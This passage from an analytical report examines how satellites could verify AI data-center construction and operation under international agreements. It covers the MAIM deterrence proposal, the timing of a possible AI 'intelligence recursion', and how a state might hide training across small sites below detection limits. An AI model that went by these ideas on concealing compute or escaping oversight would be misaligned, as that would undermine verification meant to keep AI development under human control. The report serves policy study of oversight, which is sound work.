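| 19,000 H100e (first building at Horinger) | 6.6 × 10^23 | 152 | 761 | 4,569 |
| 100,000 H100e | 3.5 × 10^24 | 29 | 145 | 868 |
| 278,000 H100e (first cluster at Colossus 2) | 9.6 × 10^24 | 10 | 52 | 312 |
| 1,000,000 H100e | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3 | 14 | 87 |

The last three columns correspond to different ideas of what counts as a dangerous run. Companies rarely publish how many operations their training runs use, but Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, and that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. The final column assumes that the largest runs have continued to grow four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI measured for earlier years, in which case they would use about 3 × 10^27 operations by autumn 2026.

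A government that only needs to stop a run from finishing can add the time the run takes to its warning window. With a million chips and a limit of 10^26 operations, it gains three days, which is hardly enough to confirm a report. For a run as large as the biggest current ones, it gains almost three months. At Horinger's first building, it would gain five months even with the 10^26 limit. Small clusters are harder to see by satellite, but they leave more time to respond after they start.

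Lower limits remove this advantage. A cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches 10^24 operations in about seven hours, so under a limit of that size, a response has to come, in practice, before the chips are switched on. The same is true if the government worries about running a finished model rather than training one, because a stolen or previously trained model could be in use on the first day.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

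One proposed strategy depends entirely on responding in time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will not let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with such a system might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents, so its rivals would disrupt the project before it succeeded. The paper calls the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

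Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project beforehand, so it needs early warning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe escalating responses, from espionage to sabotage to strikes on data centers. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review from the policy research institute IAPS, notes that the targets could also include the energy infrastructure that training needs. These responses require different amounts of warning. Gaining access for covert sabotage may take years, while a missile strike needs little preparation but is much more likely to start a war.

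Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to have trouble protecting its project by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data center and the site could be sabotaged in the meantime. Horinger's 612 days would become roughly five to eight years. The extra time would help an observer only if the excavation was visible and recognizable, and a tunnel entrance is weaker evidence of a data center than a row of chillers.

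Jason Ross Arnold objects to this strategy in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) because he doubts that rivals could see each other's progress well enough to know when to act. Chips and data centers are imperfect measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much as more hardware. His example is R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek that surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress could also come in bursts too short for rivals to observe and react to. Work spread over many laboratories and sites would strain intelligence agencies' resources. The spying needed to follow it could itself increase tensions, partly because a spy who can monitor a project can also steal from it.

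Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute this to the race for superintelligence rather than to MAIM. Without MAIM, states would still fear their rivals' secret progress, and might attack with less communication beforehand. In their view, agreed warnings, inspections and limited early steps would make mistakes less likely. This is a fair comparison between MAIM and an unstructured race, but it doesn't resolve the visibility problem, because a threat to intervene in time still depends on how well a state can see its rival's project.

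The two sides also disagree about W. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They cite another critic, David Abecassis, who argues that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections give months to years, enough time to disrupt it. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both figures are forecasts. If it took a year, even a response as slow as the one at Dair Alzour would be fast enough. If it took two weeks, only prepared sabotage or a crisis response as fast as the one over Cuba would have a chance, and only if someone noticed the start almost immediately.

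### Does seeing the building solve the problem?

Satellite images address part of Arnold's objection. A gigawatt campus takes more than a year to build, so rivals have time to notice that one of them is preparing to use far more computing power than before. Images also avoid some of the friction that Arnold expects spies to cause. Baker observes that states have been relatively open to remote monitoring. He quotes the chief American negotiator of New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty, who remembered a promise not to interfere with such monitoring as one of the earliest and easiest points of agreement.

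How much delay a response can tolerate depends on what states object to. If they object to the data center itself, for instance because it exceeds an agreed power limit, satellite images can show most of what they need to know. But a recursion is a change in what the chips are doing, which images don't show, and it could begin in a data center that has been known for years. The construction period would then already be over, and observers would depend on people inside the company, intercepted communications or monitoring equipment at the site.

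A state could also spread its chips across several less conspicuous sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a hypothetical training run split across 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would need about 6 MW, less than the 10 MW that satellites can reliably detect. Even if splitting up the work made training take 30% longer, the combined 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 38 days. The paper concludes that verifiers should track chips from the factory onward and not rely on finding secret data centers.

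To carry out such a plan, the operator would need to obtain the chips without being traced, link the sites and keep many more people quiet. The penalty for training at this scale across so many small sites may also be much more than 30%. For the largest projects, Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that rivals will know where the data centers are. Rivals will have more trouble telling whether a known data center has become dangerous, and a shorter revisit interval would not help them much to do so.

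### Acting on a mistaken report

A government under time pressure may be tempted to skip confirmation. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China is racing ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Sabotage by the United States would harm a civilian project and invite retaliation. If each side expects the other to strike on weak evidence, both also have a reason to strike first.

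The attack on the Al-Shifa factory in Khartoum shows how a government can locate a plainly visible building correctly and still misjudge what happens inside it. American cruise missiles destroyed the factory on August 20, 1998, 13 days after bombs exploded at two US embassies in East Africa. US officials believed, largely because of a soil sample, that the plant was involved in making nerve gas. It produced medicines, and the officials were probably wrong about the nerve gas, though they never published evidence that settled the question.

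The same mistake is possible with data centers, because most of them do ordinary work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' power use in 2024. The share has surely risen, but AI chips also run chatbots, search engines and weather forecasts. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to help states tell such services from dangerous projects, so that nobody attacks the wrong site, but inspections add a step to R.

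How much certainty a government needs depends on the action. Suppose that a report is correct with probability q, that acting on a correct report prevents harm H, and that acting on a mistaken one causes harm M. Acting is then better than doing nothing if

q × H > (1 − q) × M, or equivalently q > M / (H + M)

If a mistaken protest does a hundredth of the harm that a justified one prevents, a government should protest even when the report has a 1% chance of being right. If a mistaken attack does as much harm as a justified one prevents, it should attack only if the report is more likely to be right than wrong. Real harms are much harder to estimate, and a government can usually wait for another image instead of acting at once. But the inequality explains why a government can reasonably ask questions about a cleared field and should want far better evidence before bombing a finished hall.

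A government can tolerate more delay while a site is under construction than after its chips start running. A week spent on confirmation during construction uses seven days of a window that may be hundreds of days long. Once a cluster of 100,000 H100s is running, it can perform another 2.4 × 10^25 operations in a week, slightly more than the estimate for training GPT-4. A cluster of one million chips can perform ten times as many. The main benefit of finding a site early may therefore be that the government has time to check.

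### Response times

The table subtracts each response time from two of the warning windows in the construction histories, 612 days for Horinger's first building and 233 days for Colossus 2. The remainder is the longest detection lag that would still leave enough time to respond. For chip exports, the window is 150 days shorter. Both windows are upper limits. The historical cases also start from different kinds of report, such as an analyst's identification in Cuba and a public disclosure at Natanz and Fordow, so the figures are only a rough guide to scale.

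| Response | Basis | Days from report to effect | Days left for detection, Horinger | Days left for detection, Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy in an acute crisis, with a blockade | Cuba, 1962 | 13 | 599 | 220 |
| Negotiated suspension | Natanz, 2002–2003 | 433 | 179 | None |
| UN sanctions | Natanz, 2002–2006 | 1,592 | None | None |
| Short-notice inspection under an existing treaty | Estimate from treaty notice periods, with time for questions and travel | 7–14 | 598–605 | 219–226 |
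| First inspection of a newly disclosed site | Fordow, 2009; Natanz, 2002–2003 | 31–191 | 421–581 | 42–202 |
| Restriction on chip exports | Estimate, including drafting | 30–180 | 282–432 | At most 53 |
| Cyber sabotage with access already in place | Estimate | 1–30 | 582–611 | 203–232 |
| Cyber sabotage prepared from nothing | Estimate, informed by Stuxnet | More than 730 | None | None |
| Military strike | Khartoum, 1998, counted from the embassy bombings; Dair Alzour, 2007 | 13 to about 180 | 432–599 | 53–220 |

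## Which signs to look for, and with which sensor

Analysts can use a visible sign of a site only if a satellite takes a sharp enough image while the sign lasts. Roofs and cooling units stay for years, so a satellite that misses them in March can still photograph them in June. Bare foundations disappear within months, and a plume of water vapor can vanish within an hour. If a sign lasts one week and the satellite takes one usable image a month, the chance of catching it is about one in four.

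### Signs by stage

The table lists the signs roughly in the order they appear. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst can identify the main features of a data center in images with 50 cm pixels. The durations and the pixel size for water vapor are rough estimates.

| Stage | Visible sign | Sensor and pixel size | How long the sign lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Bare soil and the outline of the site | Optical, 10 m; radar | Months |
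| Foundations | Concrete slabs, sometimes the planned rows of racks | Optical, 50 cm | Weeks to months, until the roof covers them |
| Steel frame | Columns and beams | Optical, 50 cm; radar | Weeks to months |
| Roof | Large, flat, often pale surface | Optical, 10 m; radar | Years |
| Outdoor equipment | Cooling units, backup generators, substation | Optical, 50 cm, or about 30 cm to count small fans | Years |
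| Operation | Colored smudges on turning fans | Optical, about 30 cm | While the fans turn |
| Operation | Water vapor | Optical, about 1 m | Minutes to hours at a time |
| Operation | Warm cooling and electrical equipment | Thermal, 3.5 m | While the equipment carries a load |

Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough for the first stage. The 10 m image that first showed the outline of the Ajman site also shows a dark line, but only a sharper image from a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road. Outlines can also reveal plans for expansion. According to Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus*, two black outlines on a plot next to a Portuguese data center suggest that two more buildings are going up there.

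The steel frame at Ajman is an example of a visible sign that contradicts an announcement. Khazna said on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. The foundations were still unfinished 18 days earlier, so the Federation of American Scientists concludes that the steelwork could not have been complete. Even in late August, when the frame was nearly done, its eastern end may still have been missing. The Federation concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But if the term refers to the frame, any sharp image from the four months after the announcement would have shown that it was incomplete, so an analyst would not have needed frequent images.

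Images can show a hall's floor only before the roof goes on. The foundations sometimes reveal how the builder plans to arrange the racks, and an analyst can count the rows to estimate how much equipment the hall will hold. The floor was visible for at most about seven months at Ajman, and for less than five in the first of the northern tents at New Albany. An analyst who misses this period can buy an older image only if a satellite happened to photograph the site while the floor was still visible.

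Images taken far apart can also show that work has stopped. Epoch AI could tell that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025, so the buildings would probably take longer than planned. For a government that responds slowly, knowing about a pause like this may matter more than knowing the precise date of any single stage.

### Three marks of an AI data center

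A large flat building could be a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together.

Most visible cooling equipment is either cooling towers or air-cooled chillers. Cooling towers stand in rectangular clusters and have large round fans. Those at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, are 5.5 m across, or about 18 pixels in a 30 cm image. Air-cooled chillers look like shipping containers with many small fans on top. Each chiller at the OpenAI-Oracle Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 24 fans. A chiller fan is typically a little under a meter wide, so it covers about three pixels at 30 cm and fewer than two at 50 cm, which is too few to count the fans reliably. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, out of a satellite's view.

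Backup generators are narrow boxes without fans, lined up along the hall. Substations in the United States look like gray concrete lots with transformers and thin steel frames on top. In China, and in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, a building often covers the substation, so the analyst has to look for the cables coming out of it.

Each of these features can mislead on its own. A neighboring factory may own the substation, and some data centers draw their power from a plant far away. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. Even all three together do not prove that the chips inside are for AI, because other large data centers have them too. The amount of cooling relative to the building's size is a better clue, because AI chips produce far more heat than other chips in the same space.

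All three features normally stay in place as long as the site operates. Gas turbines can be more temporary, because a company can truck them in and out. Colossus 1 had 35 turbines in spring 2025, but a satellite image from October 19 shows only 12. Public complaints had led xAI to remove the extra ones. An agency that took one image each October could have missed the extra turbines.

### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

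The cooling equipment has to remove the heat from the chips, so it gives an idea of how much power the site can draw. Epoch AI first estimates the cooling capacity of a single unit from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The estimates come from statistical relationships in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Then it calculates

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

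The overhead exists because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. To get the facility's total power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness), the ratio of total capacity to IT capacity. By default, it uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two of the 5.5 m fans. The model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, about 30 MW per tower. A permit document lists a nominal water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so this flow implies 211.7 MW, less than 1% above the model's estimate.

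To estimate IT power, the analyst divides the cooling capacity by an assumed overhead. The overhead must lie between 1 and the peak PUE, because the cooling capacity lies between IT power and total power. With the default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, the building's IT power is between 175 and 210 MW. If the overhead is 1.1, IT power is 191 MW and total power is about 230 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which also draws on regulatory filings and information about chips, lists 237 MW of IT power for the whole site.

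The method is usually less precise than the close match in Omaha suggests. Depending on how the operator runs it, the same equipment can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts. Epoch AI has known the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates for those were nearly perfect. Where it had some other reference value, such as a power estimate based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. But Epoch AI had tuned the model partly on this reference data, so the range probably understates the error at a new site. A further analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

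An error of that size matters near a legal limit. Suppose an agreement bans sites above 150 MW and the estimate from an image is 170 MW. The true figure could easily be 130 MW. If overestimates and underestimates are equally common, the estimate has to reach about 210 MW before the chance that the site is within the limit falls to around 10%. Imaging the same towers more often would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from how much heat each tower removes, not from the tower count.

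Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once applied its cooling tower model to the Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was obviously unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. A smaller error of the same kind might go unnoticed.

Other evidence can narrow the range. At Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of total power per building, based on reports of power capacity, cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. At Colossus 1, the local utility had published the planned capacity of one substation as 150 MW. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that a second substation of about the same size would also supply 150 MW, which matched the utility's later announcement. Estimates based on cooling equipment at the same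 site had given a much wider range of 200 to 500 MW. But comparing substations requires knowing the capacity of a similar one, which a secretive operator would not publish.

These figures describe how much power a site could use. An image of a cooling tower does not show how fast its fans are turning, so a site with 200 MW of cooling may be running at 20 MW or may be empty.

### Signs that the machines are running

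A turning fan looks different from a still one in a sharp enough image. Satellite cameras typically record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color, leaving colored smudges on the fan. At Meta's site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, cars at the entrances and smudges on many fans convinced analysts that two buildings were operational, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*.

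A few turning fans are weaker evidence, because builders test their cooling equipment before the chips start work. In Huntsville, Alabama, smudges appeared on a few fans at another Meta building while construction equipment was still on the site. Epoch AI's *Meta Huntsville* lists the site's IT power at that point as zero. Fans that appear motionless do not show that a building is idle, because a cooling system may need only some of its fans in cold weather, and smudges do not show up equally well in every image.

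Cooling towers can also give off visible water vapor. They cool water by evaporating part of it, and the moist air forms a white plume if the outside air is cold or humid enough. Epoch AI's *Google Lancaster* treats such a plume as clear evidence that two buildings in Ohio were running. But the same towers may produce no plume on a hot, dry afternoon, and air-cooled chillers normally do not evaporate water. Monitors can therefore use a plume when an image shows one, but they cannot plan a schedule around it.

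Sometimes analysts rely on power equipment instead. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI noted that the gas turbines at Colossus 2 looked connected and had little construction around them. From this and earlier posts by Elon Musk, Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 chips were operational. The image supports the conclusion that the site had power, but it could not have shown the number of chips, so that figure depended on Musk's posts.

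An image shows turning fans or vapor only if they are present when it is taken. A cluster that trains a model for three months will probably run its fans for most of that time, so an analyst may get several chances to see them. To date the start of operation, however, the analyst needs one image in which the site looks idle and another, soon afterward, in which it is clearly running. If the two images are 60 days apart, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could have passed 10^26 operations in that time.

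### Heat from space

A thermal camera records infrared radiation from warm surfaces. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026, takes the sharpest images of any commercial thermal satellite. Its resolution of up to 3.5 m is too coarse to show a fan but fine enough to separate a row of chillers from the roof or ground beside it.

HotSat-2 appears to be working. It entered commercial service on June 29, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026), and the World Meteorological Organization's database entry *Satellite* listed it as operational on July 1. But its predecessor, HotSat-1, lasted only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *New Announcement of Opportunity offers thermal infrared imaging from HotSat-1* (2024). SatVu plans a constellation of eight satellites, but as long as HotSat-2 flies alone, the supply of new images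 at this sharpness would end if its camera failed.

SatVu claims that its images can show which chillers and substations carry a load, and whether all or only part of a campus is live. Each image covers 16 square kilometers, enough for all but the largest sites. Water droplets absorb infrared radiation, so thick cloud hides the ground from a thermal camera, as it does from an ordinary one. SatVu therefore cannot be right to advertise oversight that works around the clock "regardless of weather".

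A thermal image taken at night should be better evidence that a site is operating than one taken during the day, when the sun warms roofs and parking lots and some reflected sunlight reaches the camera along with the heat. The nighttime image should be particularly useful if the analyst can compare it with one taken in similar weather before the site started operating. HotSat-2 crosses the equator northward at noon local time and southward around midnight, so it makes both daytime and nighttime passes.

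### How well have thermal images been tested?

SatVu's main evidence that its method works on data centers is one image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. The image shows heat from cooling equipment and substations at a site that uses about 700 MW, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The mine is many times larger than the 10 MW sites at the lower limit of satellite detection, so the image provides little evidence about whether the method would work on them. A bitcoin mine also runs at high load for long periods, which makes it easy to detect.

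The image must also have been about two years old when SatVu (2025) presented it that December as a picture of "near-real-time activity". Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* notes that HotSat-1 took it before the satellite's camera failed. The image can show that a working thermal satellite detects a large data center's heat, but not that customers would have received the warning in time.

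HotSat-2 provides a better example of early warning, although from a different industry. It photographed the Hermanos Díaz refinery in Cuba on April 25, 2026, and the heat indicated that the plant was running. The Cuban government announced the refinery's first products two days later, according to SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026). Other published examples include a South African fuel plant and the roads of Riyadh, in SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite*. Refineries have furnaces and flares at hundreds of degrees, whereas a data center releases most of its heat in air or water only slightly warmer than the surroundings. The refinery results therefore do not guarantee that HotSat-2 can tell whether a data center's chillers are running.

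Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes the closest thing to an independent evaluation. Researchers at Stanford University combined HotSat-1 images with ordinary satellite images and public information, and concluded that a dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating again. This supports the view that thermal images add something to other evidence. However, the analysts knew where the reactor was and what it would do if it ran, and they did not rely on heat alone.

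Apparently no one has published a comparable independent test on data centers. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imagery as a subject for future research. One useful test would compare night images of several sites with their metered electricity use, and include some finished halls that were still empty. The European Space Agency (ESA) has offered researchers access to HotSat-1's images, so someone could begin with sites that were already running in 2023. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge when a data center starts operating, which suggests that the heat is recognizable from close up. Tests have yet to show whether it is also recognizable from 512 km, at a small site and through humid air.

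Coarser thermal images are easier to get. Hydrosat (2026) offers surface temperatures with 30 m pixels and a stated error of less than 2 degrees Celsius. A pixel that size mixes chillers with the ground and roof around them. For example, if the chillers were 10 degrees warmer than their surroundings and filled a fifth of a pixel, they would raise its average temperature by only 2 degrees, about as much as the stated error. A large campus could still stand out because it warms many pixels, but an analyst would have trouble telling which building was running. Hydrosat's planned Osiris satellites, the first two of which are due in 2027, will have much the same limitation because their pixels will be 25 m.

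Even a perfect thermal image may not distinguish a working cluster from a load test. Before handing over a hall, builders often connect large electric heaters to test whether its power and cooling systems can carry the full load. The test usually ends after days or weeks, so a second warm image a month or two later is much stronger evidence of operation than the first.

### Radar through cloud and darkness

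A radar satellite sends microwave pulses to the ground and records the echoes. It combines echoes from many points along its path to produce an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna, which is why the method is called synthetic aperture radar. Radar can image the ground at night and through most cloud.

Radar works well for detecting construction. Steel frames, fences and transformers return strong echoes, while smooth concrete reflects most of the pulse away from the satellite and looks dark. Analysts can also compare radar images from two passes at nearly the same position in orbit. If earthmovers have disturbed the soil between passes, the fine pattern of echoes changes even when the ground looks similar in an ordinary photograph. These changes are easiest to interpret on bare or dry land, because growing plants and rain also alter the pattern.

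The evidence that radar would work on data centers comes mostly from its use on other buildings. The Federation of American Scientists says researchers still need to test both radar and thermal imagery on data centers. Radar images are harder to read than photographs because tall objects appear to lean toward the satellite and metal surfaces produce bright streaks. An analyst could probably see that a row of equipment had appeared beside a hall, but would struggle to count the fans or tell a chiller from a generator.

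Radar also cannot show whether the chips are on. It measures how surfaces reflect microwaves, and a hall reflects them almost the same way whether it is hot or cold. SatVu makes this point to sell thermal images, but it is correct about the physics.

In a cloudy region, a monitor can best use radar to fill gaps during the short stages. Six weeks of cloud can hide the whole stage when a tent's frame is exposed, and later photographs won't show it. The same cloud would only delay a count of chillers, because they will still be there when the sky clears. More radar images should soon be available. Wall (2026), in *SpaceX launches 4 Earth-observing radar satellites, and 1 mystery spacecraft, to orbit*, reports that one rocket carried four more radar satellites into space on December 4.

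### What images leave out about the chips

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing power, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking how that power spreads, because it is hard to determine the number of chips, their type or the power consumption from an image. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images are valuable even if they don't show the chips, because analysts can use them to independently confirm what a company has built and how far the work has progressed, and to make a rough estimate of capacity.

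The reply is fairly convincing on power. Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, which is accurate enough to distinguish a 30 MW site from a 300 MW one. But these estimates are of peak capacity, and Heim and Pilz are still right that actual consumption on a given day is hard to measure from above.

The objection holds for chips, because some do far more computing per watt than others. Eagle Mountain has 133 MW of IT power and an estimated 151,000 H100e, while Google's Lancaster site has 137 MW and only 87,000. Epoch AI estimates computing capacity from chip details when it has them. Otherwise it infers the chips from the site's owner, which chips that company has been acquiring, and when the building started operating.

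Computing capacity can also grow faster than power at a single site. Epoch AI expects Omaha's IT power to rise by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, from 237 MW to 395 MW, while its computing capacity grows more than fourfold, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e. If an agreement limited computing capacity, satellites would show the new cooling equipment but miss most of the growth in capacity.

Identifying what the chips are used for is harder still. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, classifying a chip's work from its power consumption would be difficult if a state was trying to disguise it. Measurements at the chip would be far more detailed than measurements of the heat from a roof.

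Epoch AI can infer which chips a large site uses because most such sites belong to known companies whose purchases are public. At an undeclared site, the owner may be unknown and the chips may have been smuggled. Suppose an analyst finds such a site and estimates its IT power at 100 MW. It would hold about 64,000 H100e with chips like those assumed for Lancaster, or about 114,000 with those assumed for Eagle Mountain. If the power estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1.4 either way, the range widens to 45,000–160,000. The analyst could be confident that the site broke a limit of 10,000 H100e, but could not tell from the images whether it broke a limit of 100,000.

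## How often to look at a known site

Once analysts know where a site is, they can order images of it as often as their budget and the satellites allow. Some operators advertise 15 revisits a day, but each revisit is only a chance to take a picture, and many attempts do not produce a usable image.

### Advertised revisit rates

Companies that point high-resolution cameras at places their customers choose can revisit a site most often. Vantor, an American company called Maxar Intelligence until October 2025, operates about ten optical satellites. According to takoekino.pro's *Украина сможет получать спутниковые снимки ситуации на фронте вдвое быстрее*, which summarizes a SpaceNews article, they can photograph the same point 12 to 15 times a day at a resolution of about 30 cm. They photograph about 7 million square kilometers a day in total. Spread evenly over the world's 149 million square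 kilometers of land, that would be one image of each place about every three weeks, so Vantor can photograph only a small number of sites many times a day.

Planet Labs, also American, photographs nearly all land every day with its PlanetScope satellites. The images have pixels about 3 m wide, small enough to show a new roof but not a chiller fan. The company also sells sharper images to order. In November 2026, it announced that a European defense and intelligence customer was buying both services.

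Government satellites pass over a site less often, but their images are free. The two main Sentinel-2 satellites each repeat their path every 10 days, half a cycle apart, so together they pass over a site on the equator every 5 days. Farther north, the strips they photograph overlap, so many American and European sites get an image every two or three days. The American satellites Landsat 8 and 9 work the same way on a 16-day cycle.

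| Satellites | Best revisit | Pixel size or resolution | Basis of the revisit figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, optical | Every 5 days at the equator | 10 m | Orbits |
| Landsat 8 and 9, optical | Every 8 days at the equator | 30 m | Orbits |
| PlanetScope, optical | Daily | About 3 m | Company statement, 2026 |
| BlackSky, optical | About hourly in daylight | 35 cm to 1 m | Earlier company advertising |
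| Vantor, optical | 12 to 15 times a day | About 30 cm | News report, 2026 |
| Sentinel-1, radar | Every 6 days on the same path | 5 by 20 m | Orbits of two satellites |
| HotSat-2, thermal | About every 2 days at the equator, counting night passes | 3.5 m | Estimate |

The estimate for HotSat-2 assumes the satellite can tilt 30 degrees to either side, which would let it reach a strip about 600 km wide on each pass. Commercial radar satellites produce sharper images than Sentinel-1. *Nuclear Monitoring and Verification Without Onsite Access* (Glaser and Niemeyer, 2021) lists satellites from the Finnish company ICEYE with a resolution down to 25 cm, and ICEYE has added many more since.

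Revisit rates are still rising. Defense Daily's *EnduroSat and CACI to Build Vantor's Pulse Smallsat Fleet* reports that Vantor plans to launch 24 smaller satellites with 40 cm pixels between 2027 and 2029. Vantor says the new fleet will return to an area every 15 minutes, far more often than tracking construction requires.

### From passes to usable looks

Cloud spoils more optical images than anything else. On average, clouds cover somewhat more than half of the world's land, though the share is much lower over deserts and much higher over the wet tropics. An ordinary camera also needs daylight. North of the Arctic Circle, the sun stays below the horizon for days or weeks in midwinter, depending on the latitude, and adding more optical satellites would not help during that time.

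High revisit rates also depend on tilting the camera, which makes the image coarser. A camera with 30 cm pixels when it looks straight down has pixels of roughly 40 by 60 cm when it looks 45 degrees to the side. A chiller fan just under a meter wide then covers about two pixels in one direction and fewer than two in the other. Tall walls can also hide equipment on the far side of the building. Glaser and Niemeyer write that sharper images are no longer critical for monitoring nuclear sites. The same is true for monitoring the roofs and substations of data centers, but analysts who want to count small fans still need the sharpest images, taken from nearly overhead.

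The satellite may also be busy. 24 Канал's *Спутниковая разведка за 15 минут* explains that Vantor processes urgent jobs ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and that customers with more money or priority can also reserve satellite time. Germany's interior ministry has bought exclusive use of satellite capacity under a contract that Planet Labs values at up to €25 million over five years. A treaty organization with a similar contract would know that its orders had priority. One that bought images through a marketplace, as Epoch AI does, would compete with other customers for satellite time.

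Suppose the sky is clear for 50% of attempts, the angle is good enough for 80% of those, and the satellite takes the ordered image 75% of the time. Then the probability p that an attempt gives a usable look is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3. The calculations below use this assumed value because measured rates for AI data centers do not appear to be public.

The value of p also depends on the sign being looked for. A clear Sentinel-2 image may be usable for detecting cleared land, but its p for turning fans is zero because its pixels are far wider than the fans, so taking more such images would not help.

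### How long until the first usable look

Suppose that a sign lasts, as a roof or a row of chillers does, and that it appears at a random moment between two attempts. On average, half an interval passes before the next attempt. If attempts succeed independently of each other, it takes 1/p of them on average to get a usable look, and every attempt after the first adds a full interval. The average wait is therefore

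mean wait = T/2 + (1/p − 1) × T = T(1/p − 1/2)

With p = 0.3 and an attempt every 5 days, the average wait is about 14 days. But a government that relied on the average would often be late. To be 95% confident of a usable look, it needs enough attempts that the probability of all of them failing is at most 5%. The number required, n, is the smallest whole number for which

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success (p = 0.3), eight attempts all fail 5.8% of the time and nine all fail 4.0% of the time, so 95% confidence requires nine attempts (n = 9). In the worst case, the sign appears immediately after an attempt, and the wait is at most nT, or 45 days, with at least 95% confidence.

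| Probability of a usable look, p | Attempts needed, n | Mean wait with T = 5 days | 95% bound with T = 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 48 days | 145 days |
| 0.2 | 14 | 23 days | 70 days |
| 0.3 | 9 | 14 days | 45 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 days | 25 days |
| 0.7 | 3 | 5 days | 15 days |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 days | 10 days |

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.3 shortens the bound by 100 days with the same number of attempts. In a cloudy place, an analyst who only needs to see whether a building has gone up may therefore gain more from switching to radar than from ordering twice as many photographs.

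The same n applies to a sign that disappears. If a hall's floor is exposed for 60 days before the roof covers it, all nine attempts have to fit into those 60 days, so T can be at most 60/9, or about 6.7 days. Looking every 5 days would give the analyst 12 attempts, three more than needed. Looking monthly would give only two, with a 49% chance that both failed.

### Why cloudy weeks make this too optimistic

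The calculation treats each attempt as independent, but a site that is cloudy today is more likely than usual to be cloudy tomorrow. Monsoon clouds can hide the ground for much of a season.

For example, suppose p is still 0.3 on average, but after a failed attempt the next one also fails 85% of the time instead of 70%. The probability that n attempts in a row fail is then 0.7 × 0.85^(n−1), which first falls below 5% at 18 attempts. With 5-day intervals, the bound doubles from 45 to 90 days, and the average wait rises from 14 to about 26 days.

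The effect is greatest when attempts are close together. Independent attempts with p = 0.3 would give a 98.6% chance of at least one usable look in 12 tries. But if Vantor makes those 12 tries on a single overcast day, they may all fail because of the same cloud. Several passes on the same day help when the cloud is broken, because the gaps move, but they should count as one attempt with a somewhat higher p, not as separate attempts.

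An annual average of 0.3 could mean 0.5 in the dry season and 0.1 in the wet season, so the number of attempts needed would rise from 5 in the dry season to 29 in the wet season. A monitor should therefore use the local figure for the current season and add radar when that figure is low.

### The longest interval that leaves time to respond

The first section gave the longest interval as T = W − R − A, on the assumption that every look is usable. If it may take n attempts to get one, n intervals have to fit into the same time:

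T = (W − A − R) / n

W is the warning window from the construction histories, R is the response time, and A is the time for delivery and analysis. In the examples below, p is 0.3, so n is 9.

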